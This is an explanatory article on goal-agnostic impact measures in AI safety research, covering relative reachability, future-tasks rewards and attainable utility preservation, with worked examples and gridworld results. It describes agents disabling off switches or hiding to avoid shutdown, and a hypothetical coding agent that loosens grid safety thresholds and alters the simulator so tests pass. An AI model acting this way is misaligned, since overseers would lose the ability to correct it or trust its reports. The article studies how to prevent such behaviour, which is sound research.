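# Goal-agnostic impact measures: penalizing side effects whatever objective the agent is given

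## What it means for an impact measure to work with any goal

An impact measure is a formula for scoring how much an artificial agent's actions change the world around it. AI safety researchers developed such measures in the 2010s as a safeguard against badly chosen goals. Subtracting the score from whatever the agent is maximizing penalizes the agent for changing the world. Most of this research is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts step by step and collects reward. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent looks for the behavior that brings in the most reward over time. The designers write this function to represent the job they want done, and it is the agent's primary goal.

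A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings and that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave what became the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, a vase of water stands on the shortest path, and the reward counts only the box. The robot will probably knock over the vase, because an objective that covers only one part of the world gives the agent no reason to avoid damaging the rest. Even a tiny gain on the task can then outweigh a lot of damage. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would then need others for shorting out the electrical socket and scraping the walls, and it is hard to see where the list would end.

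*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers can usually foresee what matters for the task, but the environment part has to cover everything else, so most mistakes occur there. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad than good. A general penalty on change can therefore serve as a crude substitute for the part of the reward that designers failed to write, so they don't have to list every side effect.

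### A price on impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early formal version of the idea. They worried that a very powerful AI could cause great harm while pursuing an innocent-sounding goal. It could satisfy "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, or "cure this person's cancer" by killing her and every cell in her body. They wrote the AI's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R is a penalty for impact defined without reference to the task, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. This avoided the need to write safety clauses for each goal. One version of R compares the world with the AI switched on to the world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on, across millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could take over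 the world without disturbing some of these variables.

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, turned that feature into a requirement. His 2018 post "Impact Measure Desiderata" listed properties that a good measure should have, starting with "goal-agnostic". The measure should be "compatible with any original goal" and should trade impact against success at that goal "in a principled, continuous fashion", as in an agent that maximizes reward minus impact. Turner wanted a trade-off because "constraints seem too rigid for the general case". He later withdrew the list as a way of grading measures.

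Written out, the example is

score of an action = reward − penalty weight × impact

where the penalty weight is a number the designers choose. To compute the impact they need a baseline, which is the state of the world they compare the result with, and a deviation measure, which says how far the result lies from it. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, the two best-known measures, both fit this form.

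Turner's objection to constraints is easiest to see in two cases from *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). One is the earlier vase example. In the other, the agent's task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but we only want the agent to avoid breaking the vase.

In an example with invented numbers, breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as 0.5 of impact, and the penalty weight is 1. Walking through the vase saves time worth 0.1 of reward. After the 0.5 penalty, the shortcut is 0.4 worse than the detour, so the robot goes around. The omelette earns a reward of 1, which after the same penalty is still 0.5 better than doing nothing, so the robot cooks. A ban on all irreversible change would forbid both actions, and as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, no reward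 for the omelette, however high, would change that. They granted that constraints work well when the designers know exactly what the agent must avoid.

The agent in the example behaves as intended for any weight between 0.2 and 2. Below 0.2, the penalty for breaking the vase is smaller than the reward gained from the shortcut. Above 2, the penalty for breaking the eggs is larger than the reward for the omelette. Without a penalty, multiplying every number in the reward function by ten makes no difference, because the same actions still maximize reward. With the penalty still at weight 1, the shortcut is now worth 1 against a penalty of 0.5, so the agent breaks the vase. The formula therefore works with any goal, but a weight that suits one reward function can be useless for another. Lindner and colleagues made the same point by noting that the weight also has to convert impact into units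 of reward.

### A safeguard for the wrong goal

One reason to want a single impact measure for every goal is that designers would not have to build a separate safeguard for each. Amodei and colleagues observed that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a measure that works for one task may also work for another.

The more important reason to define the penalty independently of the reward function is that the reward function may be wrong. If the designers could be sure it was right, they would need no separate penalty, because it would already penalize breaking the vase. The penalty is meant for cases where the reward function has an error that nobody has noticed, and a penalty that relied on the same function to determine which changes are acceptable would have the same error.

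In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli described reward design as a game played in rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, the designers correct the function after seeing what went wrong, and the agent starts again. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose a round. If it also wrecks an expensive machine, the correction may come too late, because the job the designers wanted may have needed that machine. Turner and his coauthors wanted an agent that stays able to pursue the correct goal without any information about what that goal is. They loosely interpreted the penalty weight as the designers' belief about how wrong the reward function might be.

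*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same idea to define negative side effects as those that reduce the value still achievable under the unknown true reward function. The paper also cautions against treating reward functions as goals. Turner later took the view that reward during training mostly strengthens whatever computation preceded it, so a trained system does not necessarily pursue its reward. The formal results on impact measures assume that agents optimize their reward.

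Newer work has made the worry about wrong goals more specific but hasn't settled on goal-agnostic impact measures as the remedy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that human preferences are too complex to codify, that AIs therefore run on misspecified objectives, and that a capable enough agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass, which leaves the grid at serious risk of blackout.

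An engineer who foresaw that failure could patch the reward, but the researchers argue that there are far too many such failures to list in advance. They proved a lower bound on how much information about the designers' preferences a safe reward function must contain, and they judge the amount prohibitive. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, carries no information about the value of another. Like an impact measure, their solution subtracts from the reward a penalty for departing from a harmless default. But it penalizes changes in the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, while an impact measure looks at the state of the world.

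A broken vase is trivial compared with a blackout. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the vase as its example of harm that is hardly catastrophic, and grades a catastrophe by how far the agent undoes the benefits of past human activity. In the impact literature, the vase is a simplified stand-in for those benefits.

### Goal-agnostic is not value-agnostic

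The next entry on Turner's list, "value-agnostic", is easily confused with the one before it. A value-agnostic measure is one that someone could compute without detailed knowledge of what humans want. Turner quoted the underlying definition from *value laden*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A category is value-laden if an agent could not identify it reliably without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Suppose a cancer drug raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, and also raises serotonin by 5%, with a marked change of mood. Most people would worry about the mood change but not the hormone, and an agent could not learn this from the chemistry alone.

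A goal-agnostic impact measure can still depend on human values. Suppose a neural network is trained to compare two states of the world and output how much "bad change" lies between them. Its output does not depend on the agent's primary goal, so it can be used as a penalty with any goal, but the network has to learn human values to judge what is bad. Turner objected to such measures on two grounds. First, people turn to impact measures because they suspect that teaching an AI human values will fail, and if it does, a penalty that depends on the same teaching will fail too. Second, if the network were reliable, designers could already get an aligned agent by having it maximize the negative of the network's output.

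The boundary around "bad impact" is complicated. A hopeful argument for measuring any impact instead is that this wider boundary could be much simpler to describe and still include everything people care about. *value laden* compares this to a library of every possible book, which contains less information than a library with just one.

Lindner and colleagues doubted that the wider boundary is good enough. They imagined an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of something harmless like oxygen, the toxic reaction gets the smaller penalty. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight leaves the plant idle and a low one may let it go on releasing toxic waste. They concluded that the measure still needs some notion of which changes are bad,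 and that how to specify one is an open problem. This seems right for the plant, at least when the measure is as crude as the mass of waste.

A measure can also fail in the opposite way, by requiring knowledge of the goal but little else about human values. The first criterion on Krakovna and colleagues' list of desirable properties is to penalize effects "if and only if those effects are unnecessary for achieving the objective". Applying this criterion requires knowing the task. Broken eggs are a side effect if the task was to wash the dishes, but not if it was to make an omelette.

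Turner left the exemption for necessary effects off his list. He expected a measure with his other properties to provide the same benefit, and he thought the word "necessary" hid most of the problem. A reward function does not distinguish what the task requires from what merely raises the score, and breaking the vase to take a shortcut is necessary for the *highest* score. The criterion also exempts whatever a wrong goal requires, a difficulty Turner did not spell out. For example, an AI with the objective of zero spam could count shutting down the internet as necessary.

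The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Krakovna and colleagues left the objective out of their penalty and relied on the balance between reward and penalty to allow breaking the eggs but prevent breaking the vase, as happened in the arithmetic above.

### Three things "any goal" can mean

Turner does not explain in his entry what it means for a measure to be compatible with any goal, and the phrase can refer to claims of very different strength. The division below is meant to help explain these claims and does not appear in his post or the papers above.

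In the weakest sense, an impact measure works with any goal if its penalty can be computed without using the agent's primary goal. Anyone can check this by reading the measure's definition. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of worlds and the network for "bad change" both meet this condition, but Krakovna's criterion about unnecessary effects does not.

A much stronger claim is that the agent will be safe whatever goal it gets. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted this kind of safety when they sought low impact from an AI "even if it is given a simple or dangerous goal". A penalty that doesn't depend on the goal is not enough to guarantee it. A formula that trades impact against reward continuously allows the small impact of making an omelette, but it also allows any amount of damage if the reward is large enough. If a disaster has an impact of 50 and the penalty weight is 1, an agent whose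 goal gives a reward of 60 for the disaster will cause it. Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated this problem and called for an unbounded penalty and a bounded task utility, with a maximum that the AI could get close to without much difficulty. That is sensible, but it restricts which goals the agent can be given.

Another question is whether the agent stays useful whatever its goal. A commenter on Turner's post gave an example in which it does not. If no plan can earn a reward above 1 and everything except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2, the agent will always do nothing. This penalty does not depend on the goal, and it makes the agent as safe as an idle machine under every goal, but only by preventing it from doing anything useful.

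Armstrong and Levinstein feared that real penalties might end up close to this. One could start with an enormous penalty weight and lower it until the AI acts, but they warned that a million small steps might produce no action and the next might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There might be no safe range, since even news that the AI had done something could spread and alter the course of AI development. Some goals also require a large change. They concluded, for example, that a low-impact requirement would stop an AI from aiming a laser at an asteroid headed for Earth. Their workaround was to split the job between two AIs. Each calculates one coordinate and is designed to consider only the case where the other is switched off, in which the laser misses and little changes.

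## Relative reachability: penalizing the loss of reachable states

Armstrong and Levinstein compared two worlds variable by variable. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at the AI company DeepMind instead looked at what the agent could still do after it had acted. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer bring about any situation in which that vase is whole, while one that moves the vase to another shelf has given up almost nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018; revised and retitled in 2019) proposes a penalty for losing the ability to reach such situations.

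### Counting lost states

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. In a toy world, that means the positions of the agent and every object. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best policy, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent's current state scores 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance stops mattering and R is the probability of ever getting there.

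Earlier work on safe exploration used reachability to stop agents from doing anything irreversible, but considered only whether the agent could still reach a single state, usually the starting one. The corresponding penalty, "unreachability", is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. Any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called the result a "what the hell effect", because once a task has forced the agent to do one irreversible thing, the agent has no reason to avoid the next.

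Relative reachability looks at every state:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. Each term measures how much harder s is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Taking the maximum with 0 discards any gains in reachability, so new options cannot make up for lost ones. The formula does not include the primary goal, so an agent told to fetch coffee and an agent told to smash crockery receive the same penalty for the same broken cup.

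Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1. A box blocks the agent's way. If the agent pushes the box aside, it can later push it back, but it then ends up on the wrong side of the box and cannot restore the original arrangement. If this makes two of the ten states unreachable, including the baseline, the penalty is 2/10, or 0.2. If the agent instead wedges the box in a corner and makes six states unreachable, the penalty is 0.6. Plain unreachability gives both actions a penalty of 1, because the agent cannot return to the baseline after either one.

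The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room of vases where the agent can otherwise go anywhere, breaking the first vase halves the number of reachable states and adds 0.5 to the penalty. Breaking the second halves the number again and adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one, so a weaker form of the "what the hell effect" remains.

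### Compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the state in which the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small conveyor-belt restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square after each action, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. But once the person has eaten the sushi, every state containing it is out of reach, and the agent is penalized for a loss it did not cause. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

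The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another environment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the inaction baseline, the vase is broken. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent would need a few steps to reach any state with a broken vase, so discounted reachability gives it a small penalty on every remaining step. The agent can avoid these penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

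The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. The agent is therefore penalized only once for each action. After it rescues the vase, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to undo the rescue.

This baseline needs inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing further, to account for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the baseline already includes the broken vase by the time it lands, so its breaking adds no penalty. With rollouts, the penalty compares a forecast made after the drop with one in which the agent never let go, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

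### The gridworld results

The researchers tested these combinations with tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects it by trial and error. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. Performance of 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. For relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99, the outcomes were:

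| Desired behavior | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leave the dish alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase: rescue it and stop there | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box: keep it out of the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase. Those two environments mainly check that a penalty does not itself cause bad behavior. Only Box checks whether a penalty prevents damage, and there the agent scored 0 both without a penalty and with the unreachability penalty under every baseline. The unreachability penalty with the starting-state baseline passed Sushi, but "arguably, for the wrong reason", according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the results. The agent cannot restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and does not affect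 the agent's choice.

Setting γ to 1 removed the offsetting in Vase even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise have ended the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability did not prevent the agent from disabling the switch. A variant that penalized gains in reachability as well as losses did prevent this, but Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable changes.

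For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest average performance over the last 100 episodes. A function hidden from the agent scored performance based on both how well the agent did its task and whether it did so safely. The researchers therefore used the goal to set the penalty's weight, even though the goal doesn't appear in the penalty formula.

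This makes the failures more informative than the successes. Unreachability failed in Box at all eight weights. A success shows that at least one of the eight worked in that small world, but a designer without such a score would still have to find it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna recalled that a range of weights had worked in Box, but said it was unclear whether that would hold in more complex environments.

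### States, weights and winding roads

Computing the exact penalty requires knowing the reachability between all pairs of states, which the researchers considered intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. For example, ten objects that can each be in a hundred places give 10²⁰ states. The researchers suggested using a set of representative states instead.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a state. If returning to a state meant putting every air molecule back in its place, the agent could never return to any state. Krakovna preferred the coarsest descriptions that still capture the differences people care about.

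The formula also counts all states equally, although people value some far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues proposed weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback. The penalty would remain independent of the primary goal, but it would no longer be value-agnostic. By 2021, Krakovna thought a useful value-agnostic measure was probably impossible.

The most important limit for goal-agnosticism is how "doing nothing" is defined. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing soon crashes. The stepwise baseline therefore treats a crash as the default at every moment, and since a crash would spill any coffee in the car, the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Lindner and colleagues added that the ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

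A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but the researchers conceded that such defaults are hard to define independently of the task. "Follow the road" wouldn't work for an agent that operates a crane. If designers have to write a new default for each kind of job, the baseline brings knowledge of the job into the penalty, even though the formula doesn't include the reward.

### Rewarding future tasks

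Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, began with the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer was that people will want other things done in the same environment later. An agent that breaks the vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. Instead of penalizing lost states, they gave the agent an additional reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

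additional reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × V(i)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one. Each task is to reach one goal state, so its value V(i) is γ^N, the reachability of that state. D is 1 once the current task has ended. Before then it is 1 − γ, the assumed chance that the task ends at any given step.

By itself, this reward reintroduces interference, because an agent rewarded for open options has a reason to stop the diner from eating the sushi. The paper's formal test for this sets the task reward to zero and checks whether any policy earns more of the additional reward than the default policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

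Its simplest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first to the second and cannot return, but the agent can keep it in the first. With γ at 0.99, the agent will do so unless future tasks are at least a hundred times as likely to need the second state as the first.

The remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start. Both agents set out on the future task from wherever they are, and the real one collects its reward only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent N′, then

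V(i) = expected value of γ^max(N, N′)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs three steps to complete a task. The real agent gets 0.73 if it needs three steps or fewer, and 0.59 if it needs five. The real agent can therefore lose by making a task harder than it would have been by default, but cannot gain by making it easier. If the diner has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, tasks involving sushi are worth nothing, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the dish.

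The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, where it also produces the same incentives as relative reachability. They could not extend the result to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. The agent should let this happen when it would have happened anyway, and leave the vase alone the other 90% of the time. The agent cannot work out which case it is in from an average over both. A simulator can replay the same random events for both agents, but it is unclear how to do that outside a simulator.

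### Offsetting returns

The reference agent does nothing from the start of the episode, so the method uses the inaction baseline. The same group had favored the stepwise baseline a year earlier but changed their minds because of a new example. In it, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. After that, the open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but it is desirable because it protects the vase.

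*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted under her username (Vika, 2020), describes a more dangerous version, in which a car has accelerated towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. Running the light is now the default, so the agent would probably be penalized for stopping.

The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to stop, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The proposed solution was to use the task reward to discourage this. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than only once for the rescue, it loses reward by breaking the vase afterwards.

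Lindner and colleagues objected that many tasks have no distinct completed state. They also warned that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked about an AI that finds a cure for cancer. The benefits come from what people do with their longer lives, and no designer could list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and did not have a good answer.

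This is a serious concession for a goal-agnostic measure. The additional reward can still be computed without the primary goal, but the agent behaves well only if designers write that goal in a particular form. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited period and compares it with inaction over that period. The agent would then close the door behind it but have less reason to reverse changes made long ago, which people may have come to rely on. The stepwise baseline has nevertheless stayed in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction.

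### What the future-tasks agent achieved

In the experiments, the exact version with a reference agent did not interfere in Sushi, while the same version without one interfered with the sushi in every episode. The version with a reference agent also caused no side effects in Box, in a new Vase world with the vase on the shortest path, or in a puzzle with two coins and two boxes. An agent rewarded only for reversibility did as badly as an ordinary agent in Box and the puzzle, since both tasks require an irreversible action.

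The exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that estimated the values averaged 1.04 side effects per episode on that puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent with no additional reward. In the smaller worlds, the network was less reliable than the exact version. In Box, it averaged 0.22 side effects per episode, and the exact version had none.

The researchers also changed how they chose the weight. From eight values, they took the highest one that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural network. This is an improvement because designers can apply the rule without a hidden safety score. But the rule relies on the task reward being right. If a faulty reward function gives the full reward only for a harmful action, the rule selects a weight low enough that the agent takes that action.

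The method also needs a distribution of future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues made every goal state equally likely and assumed that these simple goals would cover more complicated ones. For example, an agent that preserves each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. They left open whether human feedback could supply a better distribution.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), interprets the distribution as uncertainty about what the designers want. If there is a fixed chance at each step that a human reveals the true reward function, the best policy balances the reward expected now against the ability to achieve a range of future objectives. This result supports the general form of the future-tasks reward, but not the choice of equal probabilities.

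*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the agent itself would carry out the future tasks, whatever their distribution. A robot that moves the cups to a shelf only it can reach can still do nearly all of its own future tasks, even if nobody else in the house can get a drink.

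## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changes in the ability to achieve other goals

Soon after publishing his list of desiderata in 2018, Turner proposed a measure that he believed met them, including the requirement to work with any goal. He defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Breaking a vase has an impact because it makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves enough energy and material for almost any other goal, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact because it leaves very little.

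Turner named the measure attainable utility preservation (AUP). A goal's attainable utility is the best score the agent could expect if it pursued that goal from now on. Turner compared this to the money you could make in the next year if you tried, as opposed to the money you already have. AUP penalizes actions that change the attainable utility of a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't asked to pursue.

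Like the future-tasks reward, AUP measures what the agent can do, so it also fails to penalize putting the cups on a shelf that only the robot can reach. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued that people's losses are limited if the robot can still do what they want and they can still correct it. AUP therefore depends on people being able to correct the robot.

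### Why gains count too

Relative reachability ignores new options, but AUP penalizes them as much as lost ones, even though getting better at a goal is welcome when the goal is right. Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* explains this choice with the case of a robot that expects its designers to shut it down. A robot that is switched off can't achieve anything, so hiding would raise its attainable utility for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding, but a penalty on change in either direction does. The two-sided penalty also discourages the robot from shutting itself down when nobody asked it to.

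Turner also proved that if an action changes the attainable utility of the agent's primary goal, compared with doing nothing, it must also change the attainable utility of at least one other goal, so the agent cannot avoid the penalty by affecting only its own goal.

In his model, a goal gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible history of actions and observations. The agent can always choose its own actions, so an action can raise the attainable utility of the primary goal only by making some high-scoring observation more likely. Other goals also give that observation a high score, so their attainable utility rises too. The same reasoning applies to decreases.

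A shorter proof also shows how little the theorem requires. Halving every score in the primary goal produces a second goal that is technically different. An action that changes the attainable utility of the first by 0.4 changes that of the second by 0.2. The theorem guarantees that the penalty is above zero, but not that it matches the harm.

The guarantee also requires the penalty to cover every computable goal, meaning every goal that a computer program could score. Turner's original formula covers them all, giving more weight to goals with shorter programs. He conceded that most of this weight would not fall on the complicated goals people care about, but suspected that the penalty would still increase when the agent gained power, because power helps with almost any goal.

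A real agent has to use a finite set of auxiliary goals, and the theorem does not hold for finite sets. If the only auxiliary goal is to stand by the window, a robot can smash every vase in the room without penalty, as long as it can reach the window just as quickly afterward.

### Paint and a closet

The 2018 version scores a plan as follows:

score = utility on the primary goal − penalty / (impact budget × impact unit)

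The impact unit is the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. The budget sets how many of these units the agent can incur.

In Turner's example, an agent stands near a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the next square, or enter the closet and stay there. The four auxiliary goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Each is worth 1 if met and 0 if not, and the penalty is the average change across the four. With a budget of 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the agent loses twice that average.

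If the agent does nothing, it can still achieve any one of the four goals. Knocking over the bucket rules out the unpainted square, so the average change is 1/4 and the penalty is 1/2. Entering the closet rules out being outside it, and also rules out painting, because the agent can no longer get to the bucket. The average change is then 1/2 and the penalty is 1. If the primary goal is to paint the square, knocking over the bucket scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and entering the closet scores 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent paints the square.

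Now suppose, as Turner's example does not, that the primary goal is to be in the closet:

| Action | Goal: paint, budget 1 | Goal: closet, budget 1 | Goal: closet, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knock over the paint | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| Enter the closet | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

With a budget of 1, the penalties are the same as before, and entering the closet scores the same as doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to do its job until someone doubles the budget. The larger budget would also work for the painting agent, but the designers would have to look at the closet goal to learn that they needed it. Doubling the budget also halves the penalty for every other impact.

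The 2018 version does rule out any action with a penalty above 1, whatever the primary goal, as long as that goal's utility lies between 0 and 1. Such an action can gain at most 1 over doing nothing, which is less than its penalty. In another of Turner's examples, the agent is 95% sure that a human is about to switch it off, and it can disable the switch. If the human is about to do so, disabling the switch raises the attainable utility of all three auxiliary goals from 0 to 1. The average change is therefore 0.95, and the penalty is 1.9, which is more than the primary goal can make up for. Armstrong and Levinstein had asked for a bounded task utility for this sort of reason.

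### The gridworld tests

*Conservative Agency* simplified the formula:

AUP reward = R − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(no-op)

R is the reward for the primary goal and λ is the penalty weight. Qᵢ(action) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent takes the action, and Qᵢ(no-op) is the attainable utility if it does nothing for one step. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are two, with attainable utilities of 4 and 6 after a no-op, and 3 and 8 after the action. The absolute changes add up to 3 and the total after a no-op is 10, so with a weight of 0.67 the penalty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2.

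Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals by assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so the goals contain no information about what the designers want. They hoped that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals would usually stay able to pursue the right one. Turner admitted on AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why this should work. Informally, an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a dead agent can't achieve either of two goals, and a faster one is probably better at both.

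The researchers tested AUP in five small gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals by default. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its off switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to a human. They compared AUP with relative reachability and with versions of AUP that changed one design choice at a time:

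| Penalty | Crate | Human | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
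| None | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

AUP passed all five tests and relative reachability passed three, but this doesn't show that measuring impact by goals is better than measuring it by states. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to AUP's stepwise baseline and its use of absolute change, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used both. The "losses only" and "inaction baseline" rows support this explanation, since each of these versions of AUP fails one of the two tests that relative reachability fails.

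More surprisingly, the method needed only five random auxiliary goals. If the attainable utilities of different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

All the penalized agents in the table had a perfect model of their gridworld and predicted the effects of each action several steps ahead. A version of AUP without a model compared only one step of action with one step of inaction, and it failed the off-switch test. The agent can still disable the switch after waiting one step, so disabling it now hardly changes its ability to achieve other goals. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on and the discount factor is 0.996, the one-step penalty is 1, while comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250.

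Forecasts have a separate problem because they assume that the agent does nothing after the action. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that an agent considering a jump therefore cannot take its landing into account. Penalizing absolute change also makes the earlier front-door example worse. As Turner noted on AXRP, the agent is penalized when it opens the door because the vase would break, and it can then be penalized again for closing the door to save the vase.

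The five test gridworlds differed much more in their hazards than in their goals. The agent earned its reward by reaching a goal square in four of them and by rescuing the vase in the fifth.

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colors. It can also wreck patterns of green cells, which don't affect its reward. Cells next to the agent stop changing, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

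In a game this large, the agent could not feasibly learn from an auxiliary reward that assigned a random number to every state. The researchers instead had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how its actions affected the attainable utility of that reward. It then trained on the primary task with the AUP penalty, for 5 million steps in total on most tasks and 6 million on the third task below.

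The researchers scored side effects by comparing the final green cells with how they would have looked without the agent. The results are relative to an agent trained with the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
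| Create gray cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A penalty cannot raise the highest possible reward, so the gains in the first and last rows must come from better learning. The researchers suspected that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards useful behavior during training.

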